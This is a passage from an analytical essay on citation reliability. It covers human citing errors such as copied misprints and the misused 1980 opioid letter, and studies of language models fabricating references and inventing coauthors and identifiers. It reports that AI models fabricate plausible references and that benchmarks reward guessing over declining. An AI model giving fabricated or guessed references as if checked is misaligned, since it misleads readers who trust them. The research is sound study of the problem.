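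Nicolaisen and Latour disagree mainly about readers. Latour draws an "isolated reader" facing the author and a row of cited documents. Nicolaisen takes this to mean someone who doesn't know the cited literature, and thinks it naive to suppose scientific articles have many such readers. He is probably right about specialist journals. But a person who asks a chatbot about a drug's side effects is much closer to the isolated reader, and no referee has seen the answer.

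Nicolaisen claims only that the risk keeps citing honest "to a tolerable degree", enough to stop scientific communication from collapsing. The evidence even for this is thin. Nicolaisen and Frandsen (2007), in *The handicap principle*, tested the general idea on book reviews, which take a lot of time and bring little credit. They followed the publications of economists who had completed doctorates in 1985 to see whether it was mainly strong researchers who wrote reviews, to show that they had time to spare. They report positive results, but concede that people may also review books to get free copies. The study also doesn't show that fear of exposure makes scholars check their citations.

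Book reviews and references both take time, and anyone who cites badly also risks being caught. Polished expert prose also took time for anyone who had not learned to write it. Language models save most of this time, but they don't by themselves remove the risk of being caught, so the two need separate treatment.

### Two conditions

The argument from risk has two parts. The first concerns the author's decision to check a reference. Leaving conscience aside, an author checks when:

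cost of checking < (chance the reference is wrong) × (chance of exposure) × (penalty)

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that checking a reference takes half an hour, that one unchecked reference in five is wrong, that somebody exposes one wrong reference in twenty, and that exposure harms the author as much as losing 100 hours of work. An author who skips the check can expect to lose 1/5 × 1/20 × 100 = 1 hour. Checking takes half as long, so it is worth the time. If critics exposed only one wrong reference in fifty, the expected loss would fall to 0.4 hours and checking would no longer be worth the time, though an author who took Merton's norms seriously might do it anyway.

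The second part concerns readers, who usually can't see whether the author checked. A reference separates careful authors from careless ones only if it is worth including for the careful and not for the careless:

cost to the careful author < benefit of the reference < cost to the careless author

Suppose the careful author has already read the article. She needs 15 minutes to write out the reference and 30 minutes to check it, for a total of 0.75 hours. The careless author has read nothing suitable and needs an hour to find a plausible title. Checking it would take him another three hours, because he would have to get the article and learn enough to follow it. His expected loss from not checking is equivalent to only one hour of work, so he would skip the check. The search and the expected loss together come to two hours. If making the paper more convincing with the reference is worth 1.5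 hours of work, she includes it and he leaves it out. Readers can then take the reference as a sign of care without opening the article.

Now suppose that a language model gives either author a plausible, neatly formatted reference for nothing.

| Situation (invented numbers, in hours) | Cost to careful author | Benefit | Cost to careless author | Who cites? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a reference takes work | 0.75 | 1.5 | 2 | Only the careful |
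| Plausible references are free | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | Both |
| References are free and readers value them less | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | Only the careful |
| As above, but critics expose one error in fifty | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.4 | Both |

When references take no effort to produce, the first condition still holds, because the careful author would still lose an hour on average by not checking. The second condition fails, because the careless author now finds it worth citing too, and his references look the same as hers.

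Readers might respond by giving less weight to all references. If that lowered the benefit to 0.75 hours, the careless author would again do better to leave them out. But this remedy depends on the threat of exposure. If one error in fifty came to light, his expected loss would be 0.4 hours, which is less than the careful author spends on checking. No benefit would then make citing worthwhile for her but not for him. At a benefit between 0.4 and 0.5 hours, only the careless author would cite.

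If exposure had been just as rare but references had still taken work to find, citing would have meant a loss of 1.4 hours for him and 0.75 for her. A benefit worth one hour would then have been too small to make citing worthwhile for him. The work of finding something plausible could therefore protect readers even when hardly anyone checked. Easily produced references do the most damage where exposure was already rare. It often seems to have been, judging by how freely authors copied one another's misprinted references.

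The example assumes that the error rate stays the same. If the model's references were wrong twice as often, the careless author's expected loss would double to two hours, which exceeds the original benefit of 1.5 hours, so he ought to leave them out. But he will only do so if he knows how unreliable they are, and he can't tell that from their correct formatting. The example also assumes that the author is penalized for the mistake. Journals and courts can raise the penalty, as some have, but this won't deter someone who publishes anonymously and has no reputation to lose.

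### What automatic checking can expose

Computers can also make checking easier. If software exposed nine wrong references in ten, the careless author's expected loss would be 1/5 × 9/10 × 100 = 18 hours, far more than the benefit of 1.5 hours. Authors could also run the software before publishing, which would reduce the work of checking for everyone. In principle, this could make citations more reliable than they were before language models.

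Software with access to a catalogue can answer two of the four questions about a citation fairly well: whether the work exists and whether the reference describes it correctly. But a failed search does not prove that a reference was fabricated. For example, a program that looked for Merton's Aberdeen speech in the British Association's report for 1934 would have flagged a correct reference.

Checking whether a source supports a claim is harder than checking whether it exists, because the answer isn't in any catalogue. The checker needs the full text and has to judge whether it supports the claim. Software can attempt this and may catch a plain contradiction, but it can misread an article just as a person can.

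The careless author can still get past the software. Suppose that 20 of every 100 references he gives are wrong, five because the work is invented or misdescribed and 15 because a real work does not support the claim. He runs the software himself and replaces the five that fail with sound ones. The other 15 pass, and critics still expose only one such error in twenty, so his expected loss is 0.15 × 1/20 × 100 = 0.75 hours for each reference. With the original benefit of 1.5 hours, both he and the careful author cite. Every work in both lists now exists and has the right title and date, but his list still contains 15 quotation errors in every 100 references.

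No such check can establish that a writer relied on the source he cites. The writer who got his burglary figure from the radio and later found an article to support it would pass. Software that matches claims to articles could even make this habit more common, since a writer who has already made up his mind can use it to find an article that supports his view.

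## How often scholars cited without reading before language models

The writer who heard a figure on the radio at least found an article to cite for it, but many scholars may not have done even that. *Theory of citing* (Simkin and Roychowdhury, 2011) quotes the prologue to *Don Quixote*, where a friend advises the author to copy his authorities out of another book, because "no one will trouble himself to verify whether you have followed them". If scholars have generally taken this advice, a model that cites without reading is only continuing a human habit. This is the most serious objection to premise 1, and its strength depends on how common the habit was.

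### Copied misprints

Simkin and Roychowdhury had earlier found a way to estimate this from misprints in citations, without asking anyone. In *Read before you cite!*, they examined the roughly 4,300 citations to a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless. Of these, 196 contained a misprint, but there were only 45 different misprints, and one appeared 78 times. Two authors rarely make the same mistake independently, so most of the repeats must come from people who copied the reference from someone else's list.

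If whoever first made each of the 45 mistakes had consulted the original paper, the share of authors who did so is about 45/196, or 23 per cent. The other citations contain no misprints that would reveal copying, but there is no obvious reason to think their authors copied less.

Some of the 45 were probably copying too, and slipped while doing it. Simkin and Roychowdhury therefore built a model in which each new author finds the paper in an existing reference list, consults the original with probability R, and otherwise copies. Either way, the author may add a new misprint. With N citations, T misprints and D different misprints, the model gives:

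R = (D / T) × (N − T) / (N − D)

For this paper, R is 0.22, or 0.17 after correcting for the early years, when there were few misprints to copy. These estimates led to the much-repeated conclusion that only about 20 per cent of citing authors had read the original.

Simkin and Roychowdhury's evidence of copying is good, though they first overstated it. They put the chance of repeating a misprint by accident at one in 10,000, but changing one digit of a four-digit page number gives only 36 possibilities. Their later paper, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, allowed for about fifty likely misprints. Chance would then produce about four copies of each, far fewer than the 78 observed for the most common one. They also found that some repeats came from papers with an author in common, which could raise their first estimate of R, the share of citers who read what they cite, from 23 to 29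 per cent. Of the 88 misprints they looked up, 16 were database errors. Across twelve famous physics papers, their pooled estimate of R was 18 per cent.

The argument is weakest where it infers from a copied reference that the author had not read the paper. A physicist may know a paper well and still copy the reference from a colleague's article, because that is easier than finding the original. Simkin and Roychowdhury admit that they cannot rigorously prove that copyists had not read the paper. They measured how many authors wrote the reference without consulting a trusted source.

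In *Status drives how we cite*, Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues (2020) asked 9,380 authors about references in their own papers. The respondents said they knew the contents of highly cited papers better than those of obscure ones. Simkin and Roychowdhury studied only highly cited papers, which on this evidence should be the best read. Either the respondents exaggerated their knowledge, or many authors copied references to papers they already knew.

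However, authors in the survey said that 54 per cent of the references had little or no influence on their research choices, and that they knew less about works they had found while drafting than about those they had found before starting. In another survey, *A Probe into Causes of Non-citation Based on Survey Data* (2015), about 11 per cent of respondents admitted taking references from other people's lists without ever having read the papers. The true share of unread citations is unknown, but it is probably well below 80 per cent.

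### How often the source fails to support the claim

Readers may care more about whether a source supports the sentence citing it than about whether the author opened it. Since the 1980s, medical researchers have tested for this support by comparing samples of citations with the cited articles. Jergas and Baethge (2015) pooled these studies in *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles*, and Baethge and Jergas (2025) updated the results in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*.

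| | 2015 review | 2025 update |
|---|---|---|
| Studies pooled | 28 | 46 |
| Main unit of counting | References in the list | Citations in the text |
| All quotation errors | 25.4% | 16.9% |
| Major errors | 11.9% | 8.0% |
| Minor errors | 11.5% | 7.8% |

A major error means that the source does not support the claim at all. The update's example is authors who stated that short-term memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome and cited sources that never mentioned the syndrome. A minor error leaves the claim roughly correct, such as reporting 42 patients when the source reported 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

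The figures for 2025 are lower because the counting method changed, not because authors had become more careful. The new method measures errors as a percentage of citations rather than references. An article often cites the same work more than once, so the same number of errors makes a smaller percentage. When Baethge and Jergas recounted the 28 original studies by citation, the error rate was 17.0 per cent. They found no improvement over four decades. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, also counted by citation and found a rate of 14.5 per cent.

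Error rates vary widely between studies, and judges agree less about minor errors than major ones, so the decimals mean little. The rates also don't measure how often scholars read what they cite, because a careful reader can misunderstand an article, and someone who copies a citation without reading the article may still describe it correctly.

The evidence for premise 1 is mixed. About five in six medical citations were sound, so readers were usually right to treat them as evidence. This may fit the handicap account, which predicts only that citation will be tolerably honest. But one citation in twelve was seriously wrong, and accuracy did not visibly improve over forty years of published complaints, so if authors feared exposure, the fear was too weak to make them cite more accurately.

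### A belief that grew by citation

We can learn little from averages about what happens when a whole field repeats the same claim. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the belief that beta amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, also accumulates in and damages the muscles of people with inclusion body myositis. He found 242 papers that discussed this belief, linked by 675 citations.

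Ten of the papers contained the relevant experimental evidence. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the belief, and six weakened or contradicted it. The four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the citations to this evidence. Two of the other six came from the same laboratory, and its members never again cited the data in one of them.

Claims also grew stronger as they passed from paper to paper. One study had found no trace of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two, yet three later papers cited it as confirmation. Another had suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes", and a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that they came first. Of 37 citations supporting claims about this sequence, nine were to papers that did not mention it. Similar distortions appeared in eight of nine funded grant proposals that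 Greenberg obtained.

Greenberg examined how people cited the evidence and did not test whether the belief was true. He studied only one belief, so his percentages may not hold elsewhere. But checking footnotes would not reveal the neglect of the six papers, because an author who cites only the four supportive studies and reports them accurately has made no quotation error.

Even a summary of Greenberg's article in The Scholarly Kitchen (2009), a blog about academic publishing, got the article's subject wrong. It reported that the belief concerned the muscles of Alzheimer's patients.

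### Five sentences on addiction

In January 1980 the *New England Journal of Medicine* printed a five-sentence letter from Jane Porter and Hershel Jick. They had examined the records of 39,946 hospital patients. Among the 11,882 who had received at least one narcotic, they found four reasonably well-documented cases of addiction in patients with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in such patients. They did not discuss people who take opioids at home for chronic pain.

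In *A 1980 Letter on the Risk of Opioid Addiction* (2017), Leung, Macdonald and colleagues found 608 later citations of Porter and Jick's letter. Of these, 439 cited it as evidence that addiction was rare in patients treated with opioids, and 491 did not mention that the patients it described were in hospital. Eleven other letters from the same period had a median of 11 citations. Citations of Porter and Jick's letter rose after the painkiller OxyContin came on the market in 1995. CBS News quotes an article that cited the letter and described pain patients with no history of abuse as "literally at no risk for addiction".

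Leung and colleagues believe that this pattern contributed to the North American opioid crisis by reassuring doctors, but a count of citations cannot show how much it contributed. Doctors also had other sources of false reassurance. In 2007 the maker of OxyContin and three of its executives pleaded guilty to misleading doctors about the risk of addiction.

Journalists who reported the misuse of the letter, which takes less than a minute to read, made new mistakes about it. Inverse said the letter was about patients with chronic pain, an error that would count as major in a medical journal. The Christian Science Monitor's *The opioid epidemic may have started with a doctor's letter* gave the number of patients who took the drugs as nearly 40,000 instead of 11,882, which makes addiction look more than three times rarer than Porter and Jick reported.

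### An article that nobody wrote

The publisher Elsevier invented a reference to "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, to show authors how to format their own references. The article does not exist, so nobody who cited it can have read it. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) found 398 papers citing it in the Web of Science, a large citation database. *The phantom reference strikes again* (Harzing, 2019) put the number above 500.

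Most of the 398 papers that cited the invented reference did so by accident. Nearly 90 per cent of them were in conference proceedings, and Harzing found a conference template that ended with the reference as a sample. Authors were supposed to replace it with their own, and some forgot. The mistake affected fewer than one in 200 papers in Elsevier's main proceedings series.

That explains why the article appeared in reference lists, but some papers also cited it in the text. Harzing could read 12 of the 20 most-cited papers in the group, and eight of them cited the article for statements unrelated to scientific writing, on subjects like semiconductors and blood pressure. She suspects that numbered references contributed to the errors, because they make a wrong source hard to spot, and that a fault in the typesetting software perhaps did too.

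Search tools can make such a work look real. When Google Scholar finds a reference it cannot match to a document, it may create an entry from the reference alone and label it as a citation. The entry has no abstract and usually no link, but it shows a citation count. A hurried author may take the count as proof that the work exists and copy the entry, which can raise the count further. According to a page at Rutgers University (2020), Google Scholar listed the Van der Geer article with 1,180 citations in November 2020, two years before ChatGPT was released.

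Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, describes another non-existent work with 43 citations in Google Scholar, some from papers dated 2019 and 2021. Tay, a librarian, thinks human error is the most likely source of these early citations, but warns that the citing papers are so poor that their dates may be wrong. So there is only weak evidence that people copied references to non-existent works from Google Scholar before 2022. The dates behind the Van der Geer count are more reliable, but much of that count probably comes from leftover template text.

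### Real works, human speed and an author to ask

At most, these failures show that readers already trusted human citations too much. They do not make a model's citations more reliable. Defenders of the older system can also argue that human errors mostly concerned real works and accumulated slowly, and that someone could ask the author about them.

The claim about real works is well supported. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched large collections of papers for the titles of cited works. The share they could not find stayed fairly steady until late 2022 and then rose sharply. The earlier failures they inspected came mainly from formatting problems and gaps in the databases. Their method would miss a small, constant number of references invented by people, but probably not a large one. By contrast, even the best of the 26 models tested on biomedical references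 without web search fabricated about one response in ten.

The usual human error also did less damage. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) examined references in computing education whose titles matched real papers but whose listed authors seemed wrong. When the printed reference itself was wrong, the most common error was a missing co-author, and a reader could still find the work. Some of the citing papers are recent enough that a language model may have been involved. When an author copied a reference, someone before them had probably seen the original.

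But a real source protects readers only if somebody reads it. A librarian can expose an invented article in minutes, whereas the misuse of a real five-sentence letter went on for decades. Harzing and Kroonenberg call it lucky that the Van der Geer article did not exist, since the same mistakes about a real publication might have done far more harm.

Faster writing mainly increases the number of citations to unread papers. The opioid letter gathered about 16 citations a year, whereas anyone can now generate a full reference list in seconds. The slower pace gave critics plenty of time to respond, but they did little. In Greenberg's case, the contrary studies went largely uncited for more than a decade.

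Readers can at least question a named author, even decades later. WNYC's *Doctor Who Wrote 1980 Letter On Painkillers* reports that Jick, 37 years after writing the letter, regretted that it fed the opioid crisis. The people who cited the letter carelessly had also signed their articles, but no one asked questions early enough to prevent hundreds of bad citations.

This part of the reply also covers less than it seems to, because readers can still question a scholar who publishes a reference that a model invented, just as they could question one who copied a reference from a colleague. The difference is clearest when a chatbot gives a reference directly to a reader and no author has put their name to it.

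## How a model learns to write references

A model without search writes references from its weights alone. This makes it the simplest case for testing premise 2, that training teaches the form of citation, and the part of premise 3 about pretraining.

### A reference, token by token

In *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for recent papers on RFM analysis, a marketing technique that sorts customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. The model returned a reference to a 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with a journal, volume, issue and page numbers.

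The article does not exist, but the journal does, and researchers named Chitturi and Raghunathan have published together, though with different initials. The title of a real 2005 article starts with the same four words and continues "iso-value curves for customer base analysis". Niimi suggests that the model merged several real entries into one.

Next-token prediction can produce such a reference without malfunctioning. After a request for papers, the next token is likely to begin a surname. A comma and an initial usually follow, and the list of authors is followed by a year in brackets, a title and a journal. Every reference in the training data reinforces this pattern. But only texts that mention a particular article can teach the model who wrote it, so a model may have had many millions of chances to learn the format and only two or three to learn the article.

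For a famous paper, the model gives nearly all the probability for the next token to the right name. For an obscure paper, it spreads the probability over many plausible names, picks one anyway, and builds the rest of the reference on that choice. After "RFM and CLV: Using", both the real title and an invented one are reasonable continuations, and once the model has begun the invented one, the rest follows just as smoothly. Readers see only the finished reference, which looks the same whether the probabilities were concentrated or spread out.

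Pretraining rewards knowing the right name, because that name comes next in the training text, but it never requires the model to look anything up. When the model cannot predict the name, it scores best by spreading its probability over typical ones. Published reference lists also don't contain entries that the author abandoned halfway. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that a model is unlikely to break off and say that it does not know if its training text contains no such retractions.

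### Why famous works come out right

If models learn references this way, they should do best on works that many texts mention. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dreaming Up Authors* by giving three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asking who wrote them. They pooled the real names with the names each model gave, and counted a name as an error if it appeared in only one of the two lists.

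For papers with two or fewer citations, the error rate exceeded 98 per cent in all three models. For those with more than 4,096, it fell to 36 per cent for GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and 17 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds of an error by about a third. Highly cited papers are rare, however. Of the 1.92 million papers from which Zhong and colleagues drew their sample, 37 per cent had two or fewer citations.

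The prompt required a list of names and gave the models no way to decline, so these rates probably overstate how often a chatbot would invent authors when it could decline. But they do show what a model writes when it has to answer. For papers with a single author, the models still produced author lists of a typical length, averaging 2.5 names, of which 2.3 were wrong.

Citation counts matter here only as a proxy for how often a paper appears in the training data. Zhong and colleagues tested this proxy by searching two open training collections for the titles and first authors of a sample of papers. Papers with more citations tended to appear more often. Niimi found a similar pattern in a much smaller test of 100 computer science references. Once a paper had about 1,000 citations, GPT-4.1 reproduced its details almost word for word.

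When asked the same thing again, a model also tends to repeat the references it has memorised and vary the ones it invents. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser gave ten models the same requests three times each. Titles that a model gave only once matched a real work in 28.6 per cent of cases, compared with 88.9 per cent for titles that came up at least twice. Both figures may be too low, because Naser's strict matching rule probably rejected many real works.

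These results support both parts of premise 2. The models write well-formed references, and their success with a particular work depends on how often others have cited it, which would be hard to explain if training played no part in the skill. But Naser also found that the imitation was limited, since the ten models produced no formal citations in 3,030 responses when asked about the same topics without a request for references.

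### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala proved that a language model that predicts text well will sometimes invent facts. Their theorem concerns facts that no rule can predict, such as what somebody had for lunch last Tuesday. Suppose a training collection contains 1,000 statements about lunches, and 500 of them describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else in it. An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing implies that about half of the next lunches people write about will be missing from the collection.

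A calibrated model is one whose probabilities match how often things turn up in real text. Such a model must give about half its probability to lunches that it has never encountered. It cannot tell which of these took place, and there are vastly more false possibilities than true ones. So about half of the lunches it describes will be false. In general:

rate of invention ≥ (share of facts seen exactly once) − (miscalibration) − (small corrections)

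The corrections shrink as the training data grows and the false possibilities outnumber the true ones. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong immediately after pretraining.

Kalai and Vempala say that their theorem gives no statistical reason to expect invented references. People publish to be noticed, so even a paper that nobody cites may appear in its author's CV, on a university page and in several indexes. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the problem may instead be limited capacity, since a model has to store everything it learns in a fixed number of weights. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, also suspect poor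 storage and observe that a neural network is less reliable than a database of titles built from the same training data.

Some of Zhong and colleagues' evidence supports this. They gave GPT-4o four possible author teams for each paper, all from the same field and of the same size. When papers had at most two citations, GPT-4o could recall almost none of their authors, but it scored 79 per cent at choosing the right team, after a correction for lucky guesses. It had evidently stored something about these papers that it could not reproduce. The score fell when the wrong answers included a real collaborator of the first author, though it stayed well above chance. Part of the original score may therefore have come from associating researchers with topics.

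But the same researchers found that papers with few citations hardly appeared in the two open training collections. Their search was sensitive to small differences in punctuation and capitals, so it probably missed some mentions. If the counts are roughly right, though, Kalai and Vempala overestimated how often obscure papers recur, and their theorem would apply to some references after all. Each explanation may be correct for different papers.

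### Signals before the first name

A model's hidden state before it starts to answer may already indicate that its answer is likely to be wrong. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that the model computes for each token as it processes text. Zhong and colleagues could not inspect hidden states in the commercial models, so they used two open models, Qwen3-32B and Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. They fitted a simple formula to predict the paper's citation count from the hidden state at the last token of the question. The formula explained about 60 per cent of the variation in citations on a logarithmic scale, whereas a prediction from the title alone explained 13 per cent.

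This signal also seems to affect the answer. When the researchers suppressed it, the models made more mistakes about papers whose authors they had otherwise named correctly, and more than they made after comparable random changes. This counts against the claim by Quattrociocchi and colleagues that a model has no internal means of telling true continuations from false ones. But the researchers decoded how widely cited a paper is, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can name its authors. This does not show whether or how a model "decides" that it knows a name.

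Such a signal could help a model abstain, but pretraining does little to reward abstaining. Later training would have to teach the model to use the signal this way.

### Training a model to cite

Developers can also try to build citation into the training text. The best-known early attempt is Meta's *Galactica*, a language model for science released in 2022. In its training data, a special token marked the start of each citation. A user could write that a paper uses ResNet, add the token, and have the model supply the paper that introduced ResNet. *Galactica* (2022) reports a test on 644 machine learning concepts and another on 110 concepts from other fields. Larger versions of the model were more accurate, and the range of works they cited came closer to that of real authors.

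An independent test was less encouraging. *Benchmark for Evaluation and Analysis of Citation Recommendation Models* (2024) compared three versions of Galactica against BM25, a standard formula for keyword search, and counted how often the right paper appeared among ten suggestions. In biology, the largest version tested, with 6.7 billion weights, found the right paper in 3.3 per cent of cases and BM25 in 19.5 per cent. For papers with no citations, the figures were 0.3 and 38.2 per cent. Keyword search looks papers up in an index, so it does not depend on how well known they are.

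Galactica learned to predict the paper that researchers tend to cite after a given kind of sentence. Even always naming the right paper would not have made its attributions faithful, because it did not learn to record where it got its own claims.

### From ChatGPT to 26 models

In 2023, Walters and Wilder published one of the first careful counts of fabricated references, *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*. According to *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, they had two OpenAI models write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked the resulting 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 per cent of its references and the newer GPT-4 fabricated 18 per cent. Many of the fabrications combined real authors with invented titles.

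The problem persists, at least for models without search, although a fall from 55 to 18 per cent between two models had suggested that it might soon disappear. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz and colleagues tested models from eight developers, released between March 2023 and May 2026. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it in full, including a PubMed number or digital object identifier (DOI). They then searched four indexes for every title the models supplied and inspected the close matches by hand.

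| Outcome | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated: no index contained the title | 13,580 | 55.4% |
| Verifiable: a real paper with a working identifier | 7,581 | 30.9% |
| Partial match: a real paper, but no identifier that led to it | 2,948 | 12.0% |
| Declined: the model refused to supply a reference | 409 | 1.7% |
| Total | 24,518 | 100% |

The overall fabrication rate depends heavily on which models are tested, and this test included several small ones. Among the five models first released in 2026, the rate was 35.3 per cent. The passages may also have been unusually hard. In 50 of the 69, the reference that Topaz and colleagues removed was one they had previously identified as fabricated. Some of these passages may therefore make claims that no real paper supports, in which case declining to supply a reference would have been the right response.

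The models' invented titles bore little resemblance to the fabricated ones already in print, and the identifiers almost never matched, so the models were not simply repeating published fabrications. Whether a company had released its model's weights made no clear difference, but size seemed to matter. For every developer with models of different sizes in the test, the smallest produced the fewest verifiable references. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, the share of verifiable references rose from 0.9 per cent for the version with 8 billion weights to 12.9 per cent for the one with 235 billion. This is what one would expect from limited capacity, although models of different sizes may differ in other ways.

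### Real papers with invented coauthors

A verifiable reference can still contain mistakes. Of the 7,581 verifiable references, 97.1 per cent had the right journal and 95.8 per cent had the right year, but only 51.7 per cent of the 7,478 that named individual authors had the right author list. About 3,920 verifiable references had at least one mistake, and about 3,610 of these, or 92 per cent, had a wrong author list.

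Typically the model got the first author right and invented the others. In Niimi's test, for example, GPT-4.1 gave the right title, year and first author for "Mega: Moving average equipped gated attention", but listed Xu, Sun, He and Lin as coauthors. The paper has seven coauthors, and the only one with any of these surnames is a He with a different initial.

A paper's topic narrows down the likely journals but is much less useful for predicting the fourth author's name. Other papers often shorten the list to the first author and "et al.", so a model has fewer chances to learn the other names. A list also fails if any name in it is wrong. If a model had a 90 per cent chance of getting each of four coauthors right, independently of the others, it would get all four right only 66 per cent of the time. But the test accepted lists that stopped early with "et al.", so a model could have avoided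 most of these errors by naming only the first author.

Identifiers are even more arbitrary than names. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which the title was consistently the most accurate part of a reference to a real work and the DOI the least. Topaz and colleagues describe a response that paired the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of a paper on orthodontics.

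A model that names a real paper can still get its details wrong. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced almost the same share of verifiable references, 77.6 and 76.6 per cent. But Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7 per cent of them, and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7 per cent. No model got every field right in more than 54.6 per cent of its responses.

A wrong name in the list matters mainly to the real coauthor who loses credit. Topaz and colleagues did not check whether the real papers supported the passages, so their results do not show how many of these references a scholar could safely have used.

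### How grading rewards a guess

Twenty-four of the 26 models declined fewer than 3 per cent of requests, and most never declined at all. Kalai and colleagues attribute such behaviour partly to how developers grade models. In 2025 they examined ten popular benchmarks, the tests companies use to compare models, and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but possibly less than it gave a fair answer containing made-up information.

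They proposed stating a penalty in the question. A right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses L points. A model with probability p of being right can then expect to score:

p − (1 − p) × L

Answering is worthwhile only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table applies this rule, using invented probabilities, to three references that a model might give.

| Chance that the reference is right | No penalty | L = 1 | L = 3 | L = 9 |
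|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Confidence needed before answering | 0% | 50% | 75% | 90% |

Without a penalty, the model should offer all three references, including the one that is almost certainly wrong. With a penalty of three points, it should offer only the third.

Kalai and colleagues tested this in 2026 on four leading models with 4,326 short factual questions. They also tried a simple precaution, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When they counted only right answers, the precaution lowered GPT-5's score from 0.49 to 0.42, so a developer who wanted a high score would have rejected it. With a one-point penalty for mistakes, it raised the score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated penalties of three or nine points, all four models scored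 below zero without the precaution, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

This is good evidence that common grading methods penalise caution. It is weaker evidence that grading causes models to invent references, because the experiment did not train any models under the new rule. The experiment does show that telling models about a penalty does not make them cautious enough, so developers may have to train them to respond to it. Benchmarks are also only one influence on training, alongside preference data.

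### A model that declines

Two Anthropic models declined requests far more often than the others that Topaz and colleagues tested. Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1 per cent of requests and had the lowest fabrication rate in the test, at 10.2 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9 per cent.

A model's refusal to give a reference counts against the claim that models learn only the form of scholarship. A refusal looks less scholarly than a neat reference, so we would expect a model that had learned only appearances to give the reference. Geoffrey Tillotson showed the same restraint when he admitted in a footnote that he had lost the reference. Kalai and colleagues reject the idea that hallucinations are inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain.

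But Opus 4.8 was not very good at choosing when to decline. Of the references it did supply, 21.3 per cent were fabricated. Sonnet 4.5 hardly ever declined, yet it fabricated only 13.0 per cent of its responses.

Opus 4.8 was more cautious, but it also gave far fewer verifiable references. Opus 4.6 gave one in 77.6 per cent of its responses. Opus 4.8 did so in at most 37.7 per cent, since it declined or fabricated the rest. Suppose a verifiable reference earns one point and a fabricated one loses L points. Even if every unreported figure is as favourable to Opus 4.8 as possible, it scores higher than Opus 4.6 only when L is greater than about 3.3. A lawyer drafting a court filing might well accept fewer verifiable references in exchange for fewer fabricated ones, but a researcher who intends to look up every reference would probably prefer Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough, because the number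 of passages and repetitions varied between models.

Topaz and colleagues do not establish why Opus 4.8 declined so often. Opus 4.6, from the same company, almost never did, so the habit is unlikely to result automatically from pretraining, and later training is the most plausible source. If so, premise 3 still holds for what pretraining does by itself, but developers can do something about it. However, a model that declines to give a bad reference still hasn't checked the references it does give.

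### Whole lists that look human

Models also imitate the way works in a bibliography are connected, not just single references. Scholars tend to cite groups of papers that also cite one another, with a few central works that many of the others cite. Mobini, Holst and colleagues (2026) tested whether model-made lists have this structure in *Structurally Human, Semantically Biased*. They gave GPT-4o the title, authors, year, journal and abstract of each of 10,000 papers and asked for as many references as that paper really had. They discarded references they could not find in a database and mapped the citations among the rest.

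They then trained a program to distinguish these networks from those of the real reference lists, using only the pattern of connections. It was right 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The same method picked out lists of random papers from the same field with about 90 per cent accuracy. GPT-4o had therefore reproduced much of the structure of a human bibliography without searching for anything.

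The generated lists were easier to detect from their content. When Mobini and colleagues added information about the meaning of the titles and abstracts, their best program identified the source of a list 93 per cent of the time. About 6 per cent of GPT-4o's suggestions were published after the paper that was supposed to cite them, which anyone could discover by checking the dates. The researchers had also removed the works they could not find, so the networks make GPT-4o's references look better than they were.

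Models also favour works that are already famous. Earlier research summarised by Mobini and colleagues, including a 2025 study by Algaba and colleagues, found that models choose works with higher citation counts than human authors do and prefer prestigious journals. Models also choose more recent papers with shorter titles and fewer authors. In Naser's test, the typical real work that a model cited had about 360 to 1,130 citations, depending on the model, compared with 50 to 100 for the typical paper in the fields tested.

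This bias probably has the same cause as the models' accuracy with famous papers, since models memorize the most cited works best. It makes the references more likely to exist, but less useful to someone looking for unfamiliar work. Kaplan and his successors worried that scholars gave too little credit to obscure colleagues, and models trained on those scholars' reference lists seem to give them even less. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* reports that invented references in published papers also disproportionately credit scholars who are already prominent.

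## How readers and graders respond to citations

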